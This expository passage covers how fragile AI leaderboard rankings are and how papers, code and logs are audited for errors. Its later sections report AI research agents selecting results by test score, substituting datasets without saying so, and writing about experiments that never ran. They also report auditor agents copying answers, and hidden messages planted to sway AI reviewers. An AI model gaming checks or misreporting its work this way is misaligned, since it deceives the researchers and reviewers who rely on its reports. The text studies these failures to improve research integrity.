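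Percentages of all votes exaggerate Chatbot Arena's fragility. Even 63 votes are only 0.11% of the total, but most votes are between other models and provide little information about the leader. With 64 models in the data, the average model took part in about 1,800 votes, and 63 is 3.5% of that. On MT-Bench, 92 votes are about 8% of the average model's 1,100. MT-Bench still looks more robust, but by a factor of two or three rather than the factor of about 25 suggested by the shares of all votes.

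Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter criterion than a change of order. They counted how many votes they had to remove before the lower of two neighbouring models was clearly ahead, with confidence intervals that no longer overlapped. Across datasets and types of change, this took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the order. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two. As with the Mexican households, intervals computed after choosing which data to remove do not have their usual meaning, so these results measure how far a few votes can push the scores and are not evidence that the lower model is better.

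### Removing a whole model

Leaderboards also lose data in blocks when a company retires a model and the site drops the votes involving it. This can change the order of the remaining models. Two models that have rarely been compared directly are ranked mainly by their results against shared opponents, so removing one of those opponents removes part of the evidence.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential competitor from each dataset, along with all its votes or games.

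| Dataset | Share of data removed | Competitors that changed rank | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | – |

On Chatbot Arena, 28 of the 63 remaining models changed rank, but the reported change in Kendall's tau, 0.03, means that only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs changed order. Most comparisons between two models were therefore unaffected, so the reordering was less broad than the paper describes. MT-Bench's perfect record is less impressive because only five models, and therefore ten pairs, remained.

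The useful way to check a claim that A beats B is to remove each of the other models in turn. If A's lead disappears when a third model C is removed, the lead rests on indirect evidence, and the remedy is to collect more votes in which users compare A with B directly.

### Does every narrow lead fail?

For accuracy, this check only rediscovers narrow leads, because the share of items that must be removed to erase a gain equals the gain itself. A small gain in accuracy will fail the check even if it is real, and we can see that it is small without an influence calculation. The same is largely true at the top of Chatbot Arena, where the two leading models were already tied.

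A gain is less convincing when influence is uneven, because two estimates of the same size can then depend on very different numbers of cases. The tester needs to know whether a few points have more influence than the most influential few would be expected to have by chance in a sample of that size. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, developed a test of this for linear regression. The tester sets the suspect points aside, divides the remaining data into blocks and finds the most influential set in each block. The influence of these sets shows how large the maximum tends to be by chance, and the tester compares the suspect set's influence with it.

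Whether a change is excessive does not depend only on its size. In census data on 32,561 people, removing the most influential 1% could raise the estimated effect of being male on income from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, and neither change was excessive. In a dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, removing six cut the estimated effect of crime on house prices from −0.108 to −0.035, which was excessive (p = 0.001). In data on law students, removing 77 people could reverse the sign of one coefficient without exceeding what chance allows. Removing a group of 17 only halved the coefficient but did exceed what chance allows (p = 0.019), so a rule that treats every reversal as a failure would have flagged the wrong group.

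The check also produces a short list of cases to read. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, Konrad and Kuschnig found almost no relation between the length of a bird's head and that of its lower leg, with a slope of 0.011. Removing one bird raised the slope to 0.219, and removing a second raised it to 0.288. The first bird's two measurements would look normal if swapped, and the second bird had the same value for both. Both records are probably typing errors, and they had hidden a clear relation.

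Reading the 13 questions that decide a benchmark result takes a few minutes and may turn up wrong answer keys, duplicates, or answers from B that the parser misread. Correcting only the errors that helped A will push the result towards B, so whoever reads the questions should mix in an equal number that only B got right and judge them all without knowing which method each one favours. A data point should not be deleted just because it is influential. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep a fragile result but to trust it less for populations that differ even slightly from the one studied.

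Whether the listed cases are related also matters. Thirteen unrelated questions indicate only a narrow lead. If the 31 X-rays that reverse A's three-point gain all came from two or three patients, the comparison would depend on those patients, and a standard error that treats the 1,000 images as independent would be too small.

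## Automated audits of papers and code

Deleting influential test items requires a result for every item, and most of the earlier checks need the data or the code. A reader who wants to check a published claim often has only the paper. An *audit* is an inspection of a paper, its code and its logs for errors. Software or an AI agent can now do much of this inspection, but the errors it can find depend on which of these materials are available.

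| Material | What an audit can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reported scores | Scores that no set of answers could have produced | Whether possible scores are true |
| Text | Flaws in the method as described | Steps that the paper leaves out |
| Code | Differences between the program and its description | Whether the team ran this version |
| Logs | Discarded attempts, replaced data, experiments that never ran | Anything that nobody recorded |
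| A rerun | Whether the code produces the reported numbers | Whether the experiment was a fair test |

The cost rises steeply down the table. Arithmetic on the reported scores takes seconds, while a full rerun can cost thousands of dollars.

### Scores that cannot all be true

Suppose a test set contains 40 patients with pneumonia and 60 without. A paper reports a *sensitivity* of 0.90 (the share of ill patients that the program detects), a *specificity* of 0.85 (the share of healthy patients that it clears) and an accuracy of 0.91. The program must have been right about 36 ill patients and 51 healthy ones, or 87 out of 100, so an accuracy of 0.91 is impossible. With p positive and n negative cases,

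accuracy = (p × sensitivity + n × specificity)/(p + n),

which means that accuracy can't be higher than both of the other scores, or lower than both.

Because papers round their scores, an exact test must check whether any whole numbers of correct answers would round to all of the reported scores. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, try every possible number of correct positives. For each, they calculate which numbers of correct negatives each score allows and check whether all the scores allow the same number. If they never do, the scores can't have come from the reported test set. Their program, described in *mlscorecheck* (2023), also covers tasks with more than two classes. Averages over cross-validation folds are harder to test because each fold has its own counts.

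This test has no false alarms from chance. An inconsistency proves that either the scores or the assumed test set is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The cause may be trivial. In an example from the same paper, with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, Fazekas and Kovács give an accuracy of 0.6801 and say it fits 743 correct positives and either 4,031 or 4,032 correct negatives. Those counts give an accuracy of about 0.682. Their own test would reject the printed figure, which is probably a typing error for 0.6821.

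The test can also identify a specific flaw. A public dataset for predicting premature birth has 38 positive and 262 negative recordings, and 11 papers reported suspiciously good predictions on it. Another team reproduced all 11 and concluded that the likeliest cause was the leak described earlier, from creating artificial cases with SMOTE before the split. One of the papers reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733. Rearranging the formula gives the share of positive cases that these scores imply:

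(0.9733 − 0.9447)/(0.9733 − 0.9139) = 48%.

The original data were 13% positive. Adding the artificial cases brought the positives to 244, or 48% of the total, so the artificial cases were almost certainly in the test data too. The formula is only approximate for scores averaged over cross-validation, but Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion with an exact method. They tried all 918 ways of dividing the original cases among five folds and found none that fitted the scores, but the enlarged dataset did fit them.

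Their largest application was to 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph shows a bright disc on a dark background that makes up about 30% of the pixels. Some teams scored only the disc and others scored the whole picture, usually without saying which. A program that labels 94% of the disc correctly, and all of the background because it is easy, scores 0.7 × 94 + 30, or about 96%, on the whole picture, which could look like a gain of nearly two points. About 30% of the reported scores fitted neither way of counting, and the rest fitted only one of the two. Most of the published rankings therefore mixed scores that were not comparable.

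Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, describe this result as inconsistencies in about 30% of the papers, although the original figure counts scores. They trace the idea to DConfusion, an earlier tool for research on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. In an audit of 49 papers from that field, 22 contained demonstrable errors. Their own later manual audit found 427 issues in 101 papers, and only one paper had none. Many of these issues, such as missing details, would not make any score impossible.

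Arithmetic checks work best on small test sets with precisely reported scores. A single run on 30 questions can have only 31 different scores, and 28.0% is not one of them. On 1,000 X-rays, every accuracy with one decimal place is possible, so a single figure such as 82.0% can't fail the check.

### What the text gives away

A language model can read the description of an experiment and look for flaws in the method. Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, gave six models a paper on recognising gestures from drone video. The paper reported about 99% accuracy on data from only six people, split 90% for training and 10% for testing. All six models concluded that the same people were probably in both the training and test sets.

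That result is encouraging, but it comes from one paper, and the prompt told the models to look for leakage. The experiment didn't include a sound paper for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models would have raised the same objection to any paper.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 AI agents wrote studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The journal's referees, who saw only the text, found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions mentioned the limitation. If those 10 objections count as false alarms, an objection raised the odds that a draft was flawed by a factor of only 1.1.

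Even a correct objection may not change a study's result. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. The major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees therefore had some sense of what was serious, but about half of their major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion.

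Error counts need the same caution. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a checker built on GPT-5 that flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, and an average of 4.7 errors per paper. About 83% of its flags were correct and it missed about 40% of real errors, which implies between six and seven real errors per paper (4.7 × 0.83/0.6). But more than half of the flagged errors concerned mathematics and formulas, and many would not change a result. Only 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers had an error that might affect how readers interpret the findings.

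### Planted flaws in automated research

Some flaws can't be detected from a paper's text. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) showed this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design experiments, run them and write the papers. To avoid contamination, they invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

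The researchers tested whether the systems chose results by their test scores. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their training and validation scores. The test scores followed this order in one version and the reverse order in the other. Nothing else differed between the versions, so a system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both.

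| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, same order | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, same order | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A careful researcher might also hesitate over a candidate with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score, because the mismatch could indicate a bug. Such caution could explain why the systems chose the best candidate less often, but not why The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate half the time. If a paper describes only the chosen experiment, readers cannot tell that the system selected it by test score.

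In another test, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. No program can predict random reversals, so an accuracy well above 80% or 70% means that something is wrong. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. These scores came from smaller or invented datasets that it had used in place of the ones it was given, not from training on the test labels. Some of the papers did not mention the substitution. Agent Laboratory also substituted datasets in two runs. The researchers had not been looking for this fault, but the known limit on accuracy exposed it.

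The systems also chose datasets oddly. Given 20 datasets and told to pick four, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets when it could see the best existing scores, but 18% when it could not. These patterns appear only over many runs, so each paper would look normal by itself.

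### Adding the code and the logs

The same researchers then measured how much code and logs help an auditor detect four flaws: choosing easy datasets, leakage, misusing metrics and selecting by test score. For each flaw, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone and again with the code and logs.

| | Paper alone | Paper, code and logs |
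|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Detection rate | 47% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 44% | 30% |

In a field where 30% of claims are flawed, an alarm from an audit of the paper alone would raise the chance that a claim is flawed to only 31%. An alarm from an audit that included the code and logs would raise it to 53%, and a pass would lower it to 12%.

Varga's six models did well from the text alone because the gesture paper stated how many people took part and how the data was split. In the projects that Luo and colleagues used, the evidence was often outside the paper. They had planted some flaws by hand, for example by changing the code so that the training data included the test set and editing the logs to match. Newer models would probably make better use of the logs, but they still couldn't find evidence in a paper that omits it. The experiment also doesn't show how much the logs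 and the code each contributed to the improvement, because the auditor received both together.

EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes "Into the Unknown", a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers on questions set by scientists. Of the 135 papers, 114 had integrity defects. Some described experiments that never took place, some contained figures that differed from the logs, and some contradicted their own code. An auditor would need the logs or code to establish any of these. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review 11 times out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol six times and Claude Opus 5.5 four times. The other six agents never passed. Self-checks did not help much, since reviewers found 58 of 64 self-assessments too lenient.

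An agent with access to the code can find such problems quickly. In the project that Maier describes, the journal's referee agents ran out of computing credit, so the editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

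Reading code without running it can raise many false alarms. *Beyond the Text* (2026) compares such an audit with ReAgent, a system that turns each claim into something it can run and check. The reading-only audit found most of the inconsistent projects but also flagged many sound ones. ReAgent better balanced finding inconsistent projects with avoiding false alarms.

### False alarms and missed errors

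Human researchers' code has gaps too. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, ran an agent called AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen papers. It retrieved code for 87 of them, reported 609 discrepancies, and rated 388 of those as medium or high severity. Most discrepancies concerned missing code or differences between the code and the paper's description. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced.

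Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings. They judged two (1.7%) to be wrong and 10% to be either wrong or trivial. With only two errors in the sample, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. Even at 1.7%, a paper with the median of seven findings would have about an 11% chance of having at least one wrong finding. That is still low for a tool whose findings a person can check quickly, and each finding cites specific places in the code and the paper.

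But the 1.7% measures only false alarms, not how many errors AuditOwl missed. A tool that reported one obvious discrepancy per paper and ignored everything else could score just as well. AuditOwl tries to refute each finding in a second pass before reporting it, which should reduce false alarms but may discard some real errors.

Measuring how many errors an audit misses requires papers with known errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark of planted errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the planted errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a model called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold.

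The 99% applies to papers that each had one planted error, of a type listed in the benchmark's codebook. Detection got worse when a paper contained several errors. Since AuditOwl reported a median of seven discrepancies per paper, 99% is probably too optimistic for ordinary machine-learning papers, even apart from the difference in subject. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over. Together, the two studies do not give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for any one auditor.

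### Rerunning the experiments

In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. SAI's agents downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the agents completed 105 reruns. They reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80% in only eight.

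The denominator is uncertain. 程 also reports 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, and describes the other 58 as not reproducible. The share above 80% is 8% or 9%, depending on the denominator. The 40% cut-off is arbitrary, and a paper whose main result holds still falls below it if most of its minor results need a missing file.

Some failures were real contradictions. One paper promoted its method as training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Other failures were practical obstacles, such as missing files and outdated software. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments, whether or not the results were right.

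Cost is another obstacle. Huxiu puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, with 17 of them above $100,000. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a public challenge on the same conference's papers, offered the first 750 participants only $20 each in computing credit. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and all claims in 266. It recorded at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23%.

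A $20 experiment can sometimes refute a claim about a small model, but it can't repeat an $8,900 training run. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so for each of these at least one team was wrong or had tested something different. If all 242 are among the 23%, they make up nearly half of that group.

### "Could not be rerun" and "false"

A failed rerun is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) measured this in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, using 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference. Each paper's authors filled in a form for each result, giving the command that produces it, the expected output, and any limits on what others could reproduce. An agent then tried to reproduce the results, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the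 authors.

| Outcome of the check | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Successful | 3 | 45 | 48 |

Most of the unsuccessful checks needed no action. For example, the data may be private, or the authors may have said in advance that the full experiment takes too long and supplied only a demonstration. Checks were unsuccessful for 17 of the 20 results with real problems (85%), but also for 68 of the other 113 (60%), so an unsuccessful check multiplied the odds of a problem by only about 1.4. A problem here means something the authors had to explain or repair, not necessarily a false result. The authors responded to all 20 problems and the reviewers closed them, although some results still had not been fully reproduced.

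The three successful checks that needed action show that a script can run without errors and still be the wrong one. A program may also print the right table by reading the authors' saved numbers instead of repeating the experiment.

An audit should therefore record separately whether the code ran, whether its output matched the paper, and whether anything in the code contradicts the claim. Dong and colleagues designed their agent to do this. Only a mismatch under the conditions the paper describes counts against the result itself, and even then the auditor may have made a mistake. The ICML challenge organisers withdrew a verdict that one paper's result was wrong after finding that the rerun had compared running times in different units.

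Readers have less reason to believe a claim if they can't check it because the author can't supply the code or data. But the right verdict is "unsupported", and the claim keeps any credibility it has from other evidence.

### Work written to pass

Automated auditors can be easy to influence. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment on an assistant that checks authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Rewording the authors' explanations made its assessments more favourable, although the papers had not changed. Luo and colleagues cite reports of researchers hiding messages to AI reviewers in their papers, and evidence that such messages work. Maier reports that all 21 text-only automated judges in the 936-agent project failed a basic test with scrambled words. Adding more judges may not help much, because agents built on the same models tended to miss the same errors.

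Auditors that run code can take shortcuts too. In one benchmark that Dong and colleagues describe, agents that lacked the materials for a rerun sometimes copied the answer from the paper. Artisan, a separate system, tests whether an agent calculated its numbers or found them already stored in the project. Another safeguard would be to shuffle the labels and rerun the script. If the table comes out the same, the script isn't calculating it from the data.

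Authors, or agents working for them, can also revise a paper until it passes. Suppose an auditor detects a flaw with probability d, and the team rewords the paper each time without fixing the flaw. If the verdicts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is

1 − dᵏ.

With the 78% detection rate above, a flawed paper passes 22% of the time on the first attempt and 71% of the time within five attempts, if the attempts are independent. That assumption favors the cheat, since an auditor may notice the same flaw every time. But a team that sees the auditor's reasons can do better than reword at random. An agent trained or selected to pass the audit would have the same incentive to get flawed papers through, on a larger scale.

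Running an audit before publication is still a good idea, and AuditOwl's developers intend it for that use. A team that responds to an alarm by fixing the code and rerunning the experiment improves its claim, but if the team only changes the explanation, passing the audit becomes less informative. A journal can tell which happened by asking for the earlier versions and the reasons for each change, as STAI-X did by keeping the whole exchange on GitHub.

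Scoring rules also shape auditors' work. The *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* ranked participants on a leaderboard of verified claims. One participant, JIghomena, submitted an entry on a paper about running language models over very long texts. For the test, JIghomena asked Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems twice each, which had nothing to do with the paper's method. JIghomena openly described the tests as "toy-scale" and estimated that they would earn two points, but a count of entries would still include this one as an examination of the paper.

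Some checks are easier to fool than others. A team that invents its counts of true positives and true negatives, then calculates every score from them, will pass the consistency test. Editing logs takes more work, but Luo and colleagues did it by hand to match the leaks they had planted, so a team could do the same. Logs are better evidence if the computing service records them and the team can't change them.

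Random reruns are harder to prepare for, because authors can't know which results to get right as long as the auditor chooses them after the code is final. Suppose a paper has 20 results, three of which its code can't produce. An auditor who reruns five at random has a 60% chance of including at least one of the three, with a quarter of the work of a full rerun if every result takes the same amount of work.
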